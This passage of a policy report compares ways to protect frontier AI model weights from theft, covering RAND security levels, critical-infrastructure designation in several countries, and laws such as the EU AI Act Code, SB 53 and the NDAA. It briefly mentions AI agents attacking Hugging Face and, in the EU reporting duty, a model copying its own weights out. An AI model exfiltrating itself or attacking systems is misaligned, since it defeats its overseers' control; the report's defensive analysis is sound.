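RAND's staffing figures may already be out of date because they count human professionals, not AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. An individual with a modest budget and capable agents could do work that RAND assigned to a larger team. Nuclear specialists have a similar concern. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) reports on meetings between nuclear security experts and AI developers. Participants expected AI to help attackers mostly with choosing targets and planning, though some doubted how much the newest models added. Lackner and Kara conclude that a static checklist cannot keep up with such changes. Twice-yearly reviews, which suited a slowly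 changing terrorist threat, might be too infrequent for one that changes with each new model.

A threat description also has to specify which asset the developer is protecting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote separate levels for algorithmic insights, the techniques that make models better or cheaper. A developer might reasonably protect its weights at level four and its insights at level two.

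### The two schemes compared

| | Nuclear design basis threat | RAND's classes and levels |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the attacker | Skills, tactics, equipment and inside help | Staff, time, money, infrastructure and access |
| Versions | One for sabotage and one for theft | Five levels, all for theft of weights |
| Insiders | Help for outside attackers, and a separate internal threat | Part of OC3, so SL3 and above must cover them |
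| Cyber attack | A single entry in the public text | The subject of most categories |
| Foreign states | Capability matters more than sponsorship, but a separate rule excuses reactor owners from designing against enemies of the United States | Explicitly included in OC4 and OC5 |
| Secret parts | Number of attackers, exact weapons and bomb size | None in the published definitions |
| Revision | By the Commission, after regular threat reviews | By researchers, with no set schedule |
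| Legal force | Binding on the sites it covers | None |

The last row matters most. No regulator has adopted RAND's levels as a threat that AI developers must be able to defeat, and Nevo and colleagues said they did not intend the levels as a standard. Unlike a nuclear plant, each developer can therefore choose which attacker to defend against, and can choose a weaker one if defending against a stronger one is too expensive.

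A binding version exists only as a proposal. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven US security regimes and outlined four options for AI. In the strictest, Congress would create an institute in the Department of Commerce with the power to inspect high-risk developers, test their defences and suspend their operations. The institute's requirements would include protection against state attackers. Mitch and colleagues rated this option highest for security but expected it to burden industry most. Self-regulation with government help would cost developers least but protect only some areas. They left the choice to policymakers because it depends on how dangerous one expects frontier AI to become.

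### Where leading developers stand

Few public estimates of developers' current security exist, and none is based on an inspection. One comes from Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want US developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few advanced ones might have begun work on SL4, while others were much further behind. This was a personal estimate, and Thiergart noted that no public source gives these levels. Thiergart did not give any individual company's level, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

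RAND's 2024 evidence is broader but older. Nevo and colleagues listed eight urgent measures that frontier developers had not yet fully implemented, including moving copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access and setting up insider threat programmes. These three measures all appear in the benchmarks for SL2 or SL3, which is consistent with Thiergart's estimate a year later. Most of the eight seemed achievable within about a year, so developers could have completed many of them by now.

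Both sources agree that nobody had reached SL5. Nevo and colleagues judged it infeasible to protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and thought the missing defences might take five years to develop. Nevo repeated in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that there was no way to put an AI system online and be sure attackers could not extract its weights. Cryptographers, by contrast, have had decades to learn how to use a secret key millions of times without revealing it.

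These estimates may now be too low or too high. Developers have had time to improve their security, and OpenAI tightened its controls on access to weights after the July 2026 incident. But the levels depend on what attackers can do, so a company whose defences stay the same can drop a level as attackers improve. The 2026 incidents are also hard to convert into levels, because a failure in a test environment or at a contractor shows little about how well a company guards its weights.

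### Private companies against states

Many people doubt that a private company can defeat a foreign government, and nuclear practice seems to support that doubt, since the United States does not expect reactor owners to fight a war. Its rules for other infrastructure have not stopped foreign states. RAND cites a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies can penetrate and disrupt many types of critical infrastructure, and concludes that current requirements and resources do not reliably protect against them.

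The reasons for exempting nuclear plants from defending against foreign states apply poorly to AI developers. Nuclear guards' duties are limited largely because a power company cannot buy weapons such as air defence missiles. AI developers face no similar restriction on isolating their storage or encrypting their files. A military attack on a reactor would also be an act of war, which armed forces exist to deter, whereas espionage goes on in peacetime and rarely provokes a military response. Exempting AI developers in the same way would therefore exclude from the rules the attackers best equipped to steal weights.

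The objection is stronger on cost and skill. Thiergart argues that SL5, unlike the lower levels, requires industry and government to work together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise expect that some measures at the top two levels for protecting algorithmic insights may be impossible without government help. Rules could reasonably require companies to reach SL4 for their most dangerous models and make SL5 a shared task, with the government contributing intelligence, vetting and expert testers. The aircraft orders also offer a precedent for requiring a company to limit the damage from an attack it cannot stop. For weights, the company would have to do most of that work before a theft, by keeping fewer copies.

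The cost need not be prohibitive. The nuclear industry's trade association told GAO that security improvements after September 2001 had cost more than $1.2 billion across 65 sites, or about $18 million each. SL5 for a large data centre would probably cost much more than that, but the model inside it also costs much more. GAO's criticism applies here too. If a regulator limits the duty to what companies can reasonably do, it should define "reasonably" before companies start to argue about particular measures.

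### Open-weight models and the value of theft

Some developers, especially in China, publish the weights of their models for anyone to download. If a published model is nearly as capable as a secret one, a thief gains little by stealing the secret one, and expensive protection looks wasteful.

Thiergart's main reply is that once AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, a country could lose its lead because of a short interruption, and closely matched rivals would have the most to gain from sabotage. Sabotage could also be covert, making a model perform slightly worse while its developer wastes resources looking for the cause. This is a good reason to protect data centres, but it does not answer the objection about theft. Preventing sabotage requires protecting training data, hardware and the integrity of models, and egress limits would do little to help. The argument also assumes that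 AI research will speed up so much that a delay of weeks or months could be decisive.

A better answer is that a thief gains whatever the secret model can do that published models cannot, for as long as the difference lasts. Even a few months' lead could be valuable to an intelligence service if the model is unusually good at finding software flaws. By limiting Mythos Preview to selected organisations, Anthropic acted as though the model's abilities were not already freely available. Thiergart adds that even if China has caught up, other states with strong hacking capabilities may not have.

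The objection is still useful for deciding which models need protection and for how long. Nevo and colleagues list the availability of comparable capabilities as one consideration in choosing a security level. In AI Frontiers, Nevo reserved SL5 for work so strategic that it is critical to keep out top-priority state operations. A regulator could therefore require strong protection when a model is new and relax the requirement as published models catch up. Nuclear regulators have little need to do this, because plutonium stays useful in a bomb for thousands of years.

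### Starting from losses

Security engineers also disagree about whether to begin with the attacker. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a presentation published by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in March, begin with goals and losses. They use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), an engineering method from MIT for identifying unacceptable losses and the constraints on people and machines that would prevent them. They contrast this with planning that starts from threats and adds technical controls to an existing design.

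Comer and Young listed the steps that an AI data centre has to perform, removed every step and feature it could do without, and defined how the remaining parts must behave. The resulting data centre, which they compare to a factory, would run fixed software on custom equipment with no networking, tolerate delays and interruptions, restrict the physical goods coming in and have very few people on site. They see limits to what adding controls to a general-purpose data centre can achieve.

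This approach removes routes of attack that a threat-first planner would have to guard one by one. Removing a network connection, for example, stops even a well-funded attacker from using it. The approach also depends less on estimates of what foreign states can do, on which RAND's experts disagreed most. But a commercial service that answers millions of customers within seconds could not accept these constraints, although a site for a few sensitive government users might. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* accepts similar limits on connectivity and software. There is little public evidence for the method itself. The slides claim that it can save money and cut some work from two months to two days, and they quote praise from an unnamed executive, but they report no trial of a finished site.

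A defender who starts from losses must still choose an attacker to defend against. Comer and Young set out to protect a data centre from a nation state, which justifies their severe limits, though these would be far too strict against an amateur. The nuclear rule also combines the two approaches, since it separates sabotage from theft before it describes who might attempt either. A developer could do the same by listing the losses it cannot accept, such as a stolen late checkpoint or a corrupted training run, and then choosing which attacker to defend against for each.

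## Designating data centres as critical infrastructure

A description of the attacker creates no legal obligation until a government decides which sites must defend against it. For grids, dams and hospitals, that decision often starts with designation, in which a government declares a sector, facility or company essential to the country. Campaigners for better AI security often ask for designation, but its effects differ by country. In the United States it mostly brings help, while in the European Union and Australia, operators in the listed categories take on legal duties and can face penalties.

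### What designation does in the United States

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), known as NSM-22, sets out the American system. It uses a 2001 law's definition of critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating impact on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. President Trump ordered a review of the memorandum in March 2025, but the government still recognised 16 sectors in August 2026.

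The President adds sectors to the list, normally on the advice of the Secretary of Homeland Security. Each new sector then gets a lead agency, formally a Sector Risk Management Agency, which is the government's daily contact for companies in the sector. The Department of Energy leads on energy and the Treasury on financial services. The Department of Homeland Security leads eight sectors alone, including information technology and communications, and shares two more. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does much of this work for the department.

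Every two years the lead agency assesses the sector's main risks and writes a plan to reduce them, in consultation with a council of companies and trade associations. Homeland Security combines these into a national plan. Intelligence agencies must also assess threats to infrastructure every year. They must give a classified version to owners with cleared staff within 90 days and an unclassified one to the wider industry within 180. For a developer worried about foreign spies, these assessments may be the most useful part, because RAND's experts disagreed most about what the strongest states can do.

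Companies can also use free cybersecurity and physical security services from CISA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*. The report describes mixed views of the partnerships as a whole. Some drew little interest, while others seem to have helped active communities grow. CISA also keeps a secret list of "Systemically Important Entities", organisations whose failure could cause nationwide damage. These organisations get priority for federal help, and regulators are supposed to consider the list when they set requirements.

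Designation does not by itself require companies to adopt security measures. NSM-22 tells agencies to develop minimum security requirements, but only within their existing powers, and to ask Congress for more if those fall short. The strict rules for nuclear power and the electric grid rest on separate legal authority. Homeland Security is the lead agency for nuclear power, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets the design basis threat under its own authority over reactor owners. Grid companies also face fines under a separate law.

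Incident reporting is a partial exception. According to JD Supra, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 focuses on the 16 sectors. It requires covered companies to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The duty depends on a detailed rule, which CISA proposed in April 2024. The law is most useful for protecting weights because a substantial loss of confidentiality can count as a serious incident even if nothing stops working.

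### Whether NSM-22 covers data centres

Published accounts disagree on whether the United States has designated data centres as critical infrastructure. New America, a think tank, wrote in 2025 that NSM-22 "designated data centers as a critical part of U.S. infrastructure". The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (June 2026) says the industry lacks such a designation.

NSM-22's text mostly supports the American Security Project's view. It never mentions data centres, and none of its 16 sectors is specific to them. A data centre can still belong to a sector because of what it does. A cloud company's site fits under information technology, and a bank's fits under financial services. The American Security Project acknowledges this and complains that operators therefore deal with different lead agencies. So NSM-22 covers many data centres indirectly, but no provision designates an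 AI developer's site as critical.

The same report overstates what a designation would add. It describes NSM-22 as triggering security standards and resilience requirements, but the April 2024 memorandum gave no power to regulate data centres to agencies that lacked it. If the President created a seventeenth sector on the same terms, it would start with no binding standards.

The definitions also create a problem for weights because, read literally, they cover deleting weights but not copying them. A weight file could qualify as an "asset", which can be information, physical or virtual, that enables an organisation's services. But an asset is critical only if its incapacity or destruction would do the debilitating harm. Stealing a copy of the file causes neither, since the developer can still use the original to serve customers.

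### ANCHOR-CI

In March 2025 the Trump administration ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), the American system's main forum, where companies and agencies had met in private since 2006. The system then went more than a year without such a forum. Industry representatives said their sectors stopped discussing some sensitive matters with the government after CIPAC ended, according to Smart Cities Dive.

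CISA runs the replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), which dates from 1 July 2026. It allows four kinds of council: for single sectors, for problems that cut across sectors, for industries that span several sectors, and for regions. A council for an industry that spans several sectors would suit AI, because no one would have to create a new sector first.

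Sector councils used to choose their own members, but HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* explains that CISA must now approve the councils, their leaders and their member organisations, and that its director can appoint others. Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told CyberScoop that the director can also add individual companies to existing sectors. This power could bring an AI developer into a sector far more quickly than a presidential decision would.

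By early December 2026, CISA had not publicly named any AI company or data centre added in this way. Boguslaw (2026) reported in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* on 20 November that industry groups were still lobbying for a designation. The list of Systemically Important Entities is secret, however, and could already include a cloud company or a developer.

Membership would give a developer little beyond a private forum. CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* explains that the councils are exempt from the law requiring federal advisory committees to announce their meetings and keep public records, though people can still request documents under the Freedom of Information Act. ANCHOR-CI lacks the liability protections that came with CIPAC. A separate 2015 law protected companies that shared technical signs of an attack,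 but it lapsed in September 2025, and Congress then extended it only until 30 September 2026. A developer that has just found an intruder near its weights therefore has good reason to consult its lawyers before telling a council of officials and competitors. Companies may also hesitate to rely on a forum that has an initial term of two years and could disappear as abruptly as CIPAC did.

### The United Kingdom

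The British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, the first addition to its list since 2015. A team of officials now watches for threats to them, and operators get priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre, the state's cyber defence agency. As in the United States, the designation created no legal duties. But the British definition of critical infrastructure is wider. It covers the "loss or compromise" of infrastructure, and significant harm to national security is enough to meet it, so a government could apply it to a theft that doesn't disrupt any services.

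The duties are in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. As introduced, the bill covers data centres with a rated electrical load for computing equipment of at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the data centre only for its own needs. Operators would have to register, take proportionate measures against risks to their systems, and report serious incidents within 24 hours, with a fuller report within 72 hours. Fines could reach £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

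Frontier AI sites draw hundreds of megawatts, so all of them would be far above either threshold. But the thresholds measure electricity use, which is a poor guide to what a thief could take. A data centre full of film archives might use more power than the few servers that hold a complete frontier model.

The existing regulations, which the bill amends, define the security of a system to include the confidentiality of data stored in it, so theft of a tenant's data can count as a harm. But many data centre companies provide only the building, power and cooling, while the tenant owns the machines. An intruder who reaches the tenant's servers over the tenant's own network may never touch the data centre company's systems, and the company would then have nothing to report.

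### The European Union

The European Union splits its critical infrastructure rules between two directives from 2022. NIS2, the second directive on network and information security, covers cyber risks and includes data centre and cloud providers. It generally applies to medium-sized and large companies, broadly those with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in annual turnover. These companies must manage risks to their networks and the networks' physical surroundings, including risks from suppliers and staff. After a serious incident, they must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The maximum fine for the most important companies is at least €10 million or two per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

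NIS2 excludes data centres that a company owns and runs only for its own use. A developer that trained a model in its own data centre might therefore fall outside NIS2, unless the developer also counted as a cloud provider, even though that data centre would hold the most valuable copy of the model. A separate law, the EU AI Act, places duties on model developers.

Under NIS2, an incident is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. A European Commission regulation from October 2024 adds detail for digital companies. It requires a data centre provider to report breaches of physical access to the site and suspected malicious acts that compromise the confidentiality of data "related to the provision of" its service. It is arguable whether a tenant's model weights are related to the provider's service in this sense. The regulation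 also treats an incident as significant if it could let someone take the company's own trade secrets. That test fits model weights well, but it protects a developer only if the regulation covers the developer itself.

The other directive, on the resilience of critical entities (CER), deals with physical dangers such as sabotage and natural disasters. Governments can identify a data centre company as critical under it, but the directive exempts digital infrastructure from its main duties, including its rules on physical resilience and background checks. The drafters wanted to avoid regulating the same companies twice, and NIS2 does require some physical protection. But NIS2 is a directive on cyber risk, so it gives regulators less basis for requiring fences, guards and vetting. Member states may set stricter national rules, so a government can close this gap itself. The CER Directive also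 measures harm by the disruption of an essential service, so theft alone would not count.

### Australia

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (the SOCI Act) comes closest to treating theft as an infrastructure problem. It covers the data storage and processing sector, where operators must keep a written risk management program that deals with hazards from cyber attacks, people with access, suppliers, and physical or natural events. The operator's board must approve a report on the program every year.

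The operator has to consider how each hazard could affect the site's availability, integrity and reliability, and the confidentiality of any information stored there, so the theft of a tenant's data counts. However, an operator has 12 hours to report an attack that seriously disrupts essential services, but 72 hours to report one that affects only confidentiality. For model weights, these deadlines should be reversed, because a quick report might still stop a transfer, whereas customers notice an outage immediately.

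Under the Act, a commercial data centre is critical only if it mainly serves government or stores important data for other critical infrastructure, such as the personal records of at least 20,000 people. A data centre that served only an AI developer would probably not qualify, however valuable the model it stored.

### Ranking sites by risk, as with chemicals

Unlike all of these, the American programme for chemical plants selected individual sites, so nobody had to decide whether the whole chemical industry was critical. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which began in 2007, the government published a list of more than 300 chemicals with a threshold amount for each. A site that held more than the threshold had to report its holdings, usually within 60 days. Officials then assessed the likely consequences of an attack, the site's weaknesses and the threat, and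 decided that most sites were not high-risk. They placed the rest, about 3,200 when the programme ended, in four tiers.

A high-risk site had to assess its weaknesses and write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, including ones for perimeters, deliveries, cyber security and staff vetting. The standards were tougher for higher tiers. CISA approved each plan, inspected the site, and could impose fines or order the site to close. But it could not reject a plan for lacking a particular measure, so owners could choose how to meet the standards.

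CFATS treated theft as a separate danger from toxic release. Its threshold for chlorine was 2,500 pounds for release, but only 500 pounds for theft for use as a weapon. A smaller amount can be dangerous when stolen because the thief can choose where to use it. Rules for protecting model weights need the same distinction. Losing one server that holds a complete copy of a frontier model would barely disrupt the service, since the developer has many others, but a thief needs only that server to get the whole model.

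A similar programme for AI would list models instead of chemicals. Developers would report every site that holds a full copy of a listed model, and the government would sort the sites into tiers. This would cover a small office with one evaluation server, which an electricity threshold misses, and exclude a large data centre that hosts only video. The reporting duty would have to fall on developers because, while a chemical plant's owner knows what is in its tanks, an AI data centre's owner may not know which models its tenant runs.

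Congress authorised CFATS only for limited periods, and the authority lapsed on 28 July 2023 even though the chemicals were no less dangerous. CISA could no longer require security plans, inspect sites or check staff against the government's terrorist watch list, and fell back on voluntary advice. An AI regime on short authorisations could lapse in the same way, and companies deciding whether to build expensive protection into a new site would have to guess whether the rule would still be in force when construction finished.

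| Scheme | Data centres covered | What is mandatory | Does theft of a tenant's data count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, NSM-22 | Not named; many fall under other sectors | Almost nothing by itself | Not in the definition |
| US, CFATS (until July 2023) | None as such; chemical sites only | Reports of holdings; plans and inspections for high-risk sites | Not directly, but theft of chemicals did |
| UK designation, 2024 | Data centres as a class | Nothing | It can, if national security suffers |
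| UK bill, as introduced | 1 megawatt and above, or 10 for own use | Registration, security measures, incident reports | Yes, if it affects the operator's systems |
| EU, NIS2 | Medium and large commercial providers | Risk management and incident reports | Often, but the landlord's duty is unclear |
| EU, CER Directive | Governments may list them | Main duties do not apply | No |
| Australia, SOCI Act | Those serving government or other critical infrastructure | Risk management program, annual report, incident reports | Yes |

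### The case for an AI sector

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026, recommends that the President make AI its own critical infrastructure sector. It defines the sector as everything whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy and run AI systems, including data centres, specialised chips and the platforms that deliver models to customers. The definition also explicitly includes model weights, which no existing sector's definition does.

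The report applies four questions that CISA proposed in 2021 for judging possible sectors: do the members share a common function, would disruption have debilitating effects, do existing rules leave the risks poorly managed, and would the sector benefit from the coordination that designation brings?

AI easily meets the first condition, and the case that it meets the second is stronger than it was two years ago. The American Security Project counts more than 440 government uses of AI whose output is the main basis for decisions with serious effects on citizens or national security, and reports that 60 per cent of US infrastructure operators have adopted AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that a few companies build the models everyone else relies on, so one weakness can spread widely. The third condition provides the best argument for designation as a protection against theft, since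 no federal agency is responsible for checking that a developer can protect its weights. Whether AI meets the fourth depends on how well the councils work, and their record is mixed.

Both groups want federal security baselines as well as the designation. Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to give the executive branch power to set them for AI infrastructure. The American Security Project wants them to cover cyber and physical security, and also wants more money and staff for CISA. These requests are sensible, but by making them the groups concede that the designation would not be enough on its own. If Congress passed a law with binding baselines, it could define the covered sites in that law and would not need a seventeenth sector.

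Lawmakers can try to protect an industry without designating it as critical infrastructure. Biotechnology, like data centres, has no designation of its own, but according to Starks (2026), in *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA*, a bipartisan group has proposed a bill that would direct CISA to strengthen the industry's cyber defences.

### Turf, uneven sectors and surveillance

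Former officials expect AI to be designated eventually but doubt that it will go smoothly. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Hayden predicts that agencies will fight over which of them should lead. He says the long effort to create a sector for space systems stalled partly because every agency had to agree on who would lead it. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes CISA, which already coordinates across the government. But the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken larger roles in AI policy under President Trump, and CISA's position looks weak. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in November that CISA was missing from public discussion of the task force, and that experts thought the task force could have trouble dealing with infrastructure operators without CISA.

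CISA's leaders are also less attached to sectors than the campaigners are. CyberScoop's *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up* reports that Nick Andersen, the agency's acting director, argued in March 2026 that working relationships should matter more than formal lead roles. According to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, the agency is moving its focus from broad sectors to the systems that adversaries are most likely to attack, which Andersen called the "crown jewels". This approach suits the protection of model weights better than designating a whole sector does, because a definition that stretches from chip factories to customer platforms would cover thousands of firms, most of which never hold a frontier model.

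Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, doubts that telling an AI sector to function like the other 16 critical infrastructure sectors would mean much, because those are "all over the place" in how they function. Electricity has strong companies, long practice and binding standards, while other sectors have little more than a council. An AI sector would begin with rich companies, but they compete fiercely and have no habit of working together on security.

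Boguslaw objects on political grounds, citing unnamed sources who said the designation would serve largely to increase surveillance of people who criticise AI, by making it easier for companies and law enforcement to exchange information about them. The sources are predicting how officials would use the designation, and NSM-22 requires agencies to follow privacy and civil liberties law. But the concern has some basis, because the memorandum encourages information sharing with the FBI and the ANCHOR-CI councils meet in private. Protecting weights does not require keeping files on protesters, so a law could limit sharing to technical details of attacks and to people with a specific link to an attack. This would also make the scheme easier to defend in public.

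### Continuity and secrecy

The most serious objection to designating data centres as critical infrastructure is that designation is meant to keep services running, and effort spent on that may do nothing to keep model weights secret.

American practice largely supports this. One example is the definition in NSM-22. Another is CI Fortify, CISA's main 2026 initiative for operators, which is not binding and concerns operating through disruption. CISA asks operators to prepare for a crisis in which telecommunications, the internet and suppliers become unreliable, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). The American Security Project's proposals have a similar emphasis. The group calls "continuity of compute" a national priority and wants at least $500 billion of extra investment in computing by 2030, compared with $2 billion for cyber and physical defences.

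The American Security Project also recommends duplicate systems in different buildings and regions, so that one can take over when another fails. Duplicating a deployed model would create more copies of its weights, which conflicts with RAND's advice to keep copies on a few monitored systems. An operator could follow both recommendations only by limiting the spare capacity to less sensitive models, or by keeping the standby copies encrypted and releasing the keys in an emergency.

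The objection is weaker when applied to infrastructure law in general. Australian law covers the confidentiality of stored information, NIS2 includes it in the definition of an incident, and CFATS treated the theft of chemicals as a separate danger from an attack that releases them. The 2022 US reporting law also covers loss of confidentiality. Congress could add the unauthorised copying of certain models to the US definition of critical infrastructure as a second kind of harm.

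Changing the definition would not settle how strong the protection must be. None of the British, European or Australian laws specifies an attacker that a data centre must be able to defeat. They require "appropriate" or "proportionate" measures, which an operator could satisfy with defences that stop criminals but not a foreign intelligence service. For protecting weights, designation is most useful as a way to give developers intelligence and expert help. A duty to withstand a defined attacker requires a separate law, and CFATS is a better model for that law than the designation of a new sector.

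### Sites abroad

Designation also does not extend to data centres abroad. OpenAI has active or planned Stargate sites in countries including Norway and Japan, and in May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The White House memorandum directs agencies to consider foreign systems on which the United States depends and directs the State Department to work with other governments, but it does not give CISA the power to inspect a data centre in Abu Dhabi. The American Security Project found no legal framework that defines what the US government owes to privately owned American AI sites abroad. Iranian drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf exposed this gap in March 2026.

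Storing model weights overseas exposes them to the host country's laws as well as to theft. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists model weights among the assets that could attract foreign intelligence services, and warns that host governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. Even close allies have intelligence laws that do not always match American interests. A developer could therefore lose control of its weights through a valid legal order. Physical security would not prevent this, and an American designation of the data centre as critical infrastructure would not exempt the company from the order.

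A data centre operator in the European Union has to comply with NIS2, and one in Britain will have similar duties once the legislation is in force. Host governments might argue that these rules fill the gap, but they protect the host's economy and the people who use its services. They give a foreign regulator no particular reason to care whether an American developer keeps its lead.

Brookings argues that the useful question is which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and on what conditions. For weights, this suggests deciding separately where each copy can be held. A small model for local customers could run almost anywhere. A late checkpoint of an unreleased frontier model could be limited to countries where the developer's government can inspect the site, or where a treaty or contract gives it equivalent rights. Unlike a national critical infrastructure designation, conditions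 in contracts and export licences can continue to apply when a model or its chips cross a border.

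## Laws and contracts that name model weights

Infrastructure laws impose duties on a site or a company, so a model's protection depends on where its developer stores it. A few newer rules apply to the model itself, and several mention its weights. The European Union, California and New York have passed such laws, and the US Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write security duties for AI into its contracts. These rules differ most in how much they let the developer decide.

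### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This group broadly covers models as capable as the most advanced ones, and the Act presumes that a model belongs to it if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An introductory passage in the Act lists theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised releases among the dangers, and suggests securing the weights, algorithms, servers and datasets.

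This duty applies to a model wherever it is stored. It therefore covers a data centre that a developer runs only for its own use, which NIS2 leaves out, and American developers who offer their models in Europe but store the weights in the United States.

The Act does not define "adequate". The detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. Companies that don't sign it must find another way to show that they comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

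Under the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), each signatory first writes down which attackers it intends to stop. The list must include insiders, non-state outsiders, and any other attackers the company expects. A March 2025 draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final text sets no minimum. A signatory can decide whether to prepare for a foreign intelligence service, but it must take its models' abilities into account. A company that had just announced a model with exceptional hacking skills would find it hard to argue that no state would try to steal it.

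The chapter then lists measures for protecting weights that the developer has not published:

- a secure register of every device and location that holds a copy
- access controls, and alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device
- encryption of stored weights and of weights in transit
- confidential computing, which uses features of the chip to shield the weights while the model runs
- restricted physical access to data centres, with regular inspections for unauthorised people and devices
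- background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change the weights

A signatory may use other measures instead if they achieve the same objectives. The register is the most useful item, because a developer cannot guard copies it has lost track of.

A model is exempt from these security commitments if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This applies the principle that protection should relax as published models catch up. The Code does not specify how to compare two models when one is better at programming and the other at biology.

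Signatories of the Code must send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including theft of its weights or the model copying its own weights out. Five days is a long time if a transfer is still under way, and NIS2 requires a first warning within 24 hours.

The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can now demand information and access to models, order recalls, and fine a provider up to three per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. There appears to be no public decision on what "adequate" security for weights means, so the Code remains the best guide.

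The Code's chairs explained in a note on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had drafted the chapter assuming about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. They warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon stop identifying the right ones. With so few providers, regulators could examine each one closely, much as nuclear regulators do with each reactor.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A compute threshold is easy to check, but it can miss a powerful model trained efficiently.

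Each of these large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could comply with a weak plan if it described the plan accurately and followed it. Because breaking its own framework is a violation, a cautious developer also has a reason to promise less. Developers may leave out details that would endanger their security, which is sensible but gives outsiders little basis for judging the plan.

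SB 53's reporting duty is poorly suited to the theft of model weights. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign agency quietly copied a model for its own analysts, the developer would probably not have to report it.

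The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is about 0.5% of what Google reportedly spent training Gemini Ultra in 2023, so the embarrassment of a public case may matter more to a large developer than the fine.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report the theft of weights if it showed an increased risk of serious harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including its requirement for a published framework. New York kept a 72-hour reporting deadline, shorter than SB 53's, and created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for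 later ones.

A company that operates in both Europe and California can largely meet these duties with one document. METR (2025) published a sample framework that combines the requirements of the EU Code and SB 53. Californians who read such a document could therefore see measures from the Code's longer list that SB 53 does not require.

Congress may override parts of the state laws. A bipartisan draft bill published in June would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily block certain state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). If a federal law displaced SB 53 without imposing its own security duty, American developers would lose their only general legal obligation to explain how they protect their weights.

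### Section 1513 and the Pentagon's contracts

The US federal government has relied on its power as a customer. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of physical and cyber security standards for the AI that the Pentagon acquires. The section defines this technology to include model weights, source code, training data and development methods, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The definition therefore covers the algorithmic insights for which RAND wrote separate security levels.

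The framework has to cover:

- risks from the Pentagon's workforce, including insider threats
- training in AI security
- supply chain risks, such as counterfeit parts and poisoned data
- deliberate tampering with AI systems
- unintended exposure or theft of systems and data
- day-to-day security management, including monitoring and incident reports
- commercial products for continuous monitoring

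Security must be proportionate to the harm that stealing or tampering with the technology would cause. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the computers the government uses for intelligence, military command and related work. This is the most demanding standard for weights in any of the enacted laws. The Pentagon can copy existing practice to meet it, whereas the EU's "adequate" is very vague.

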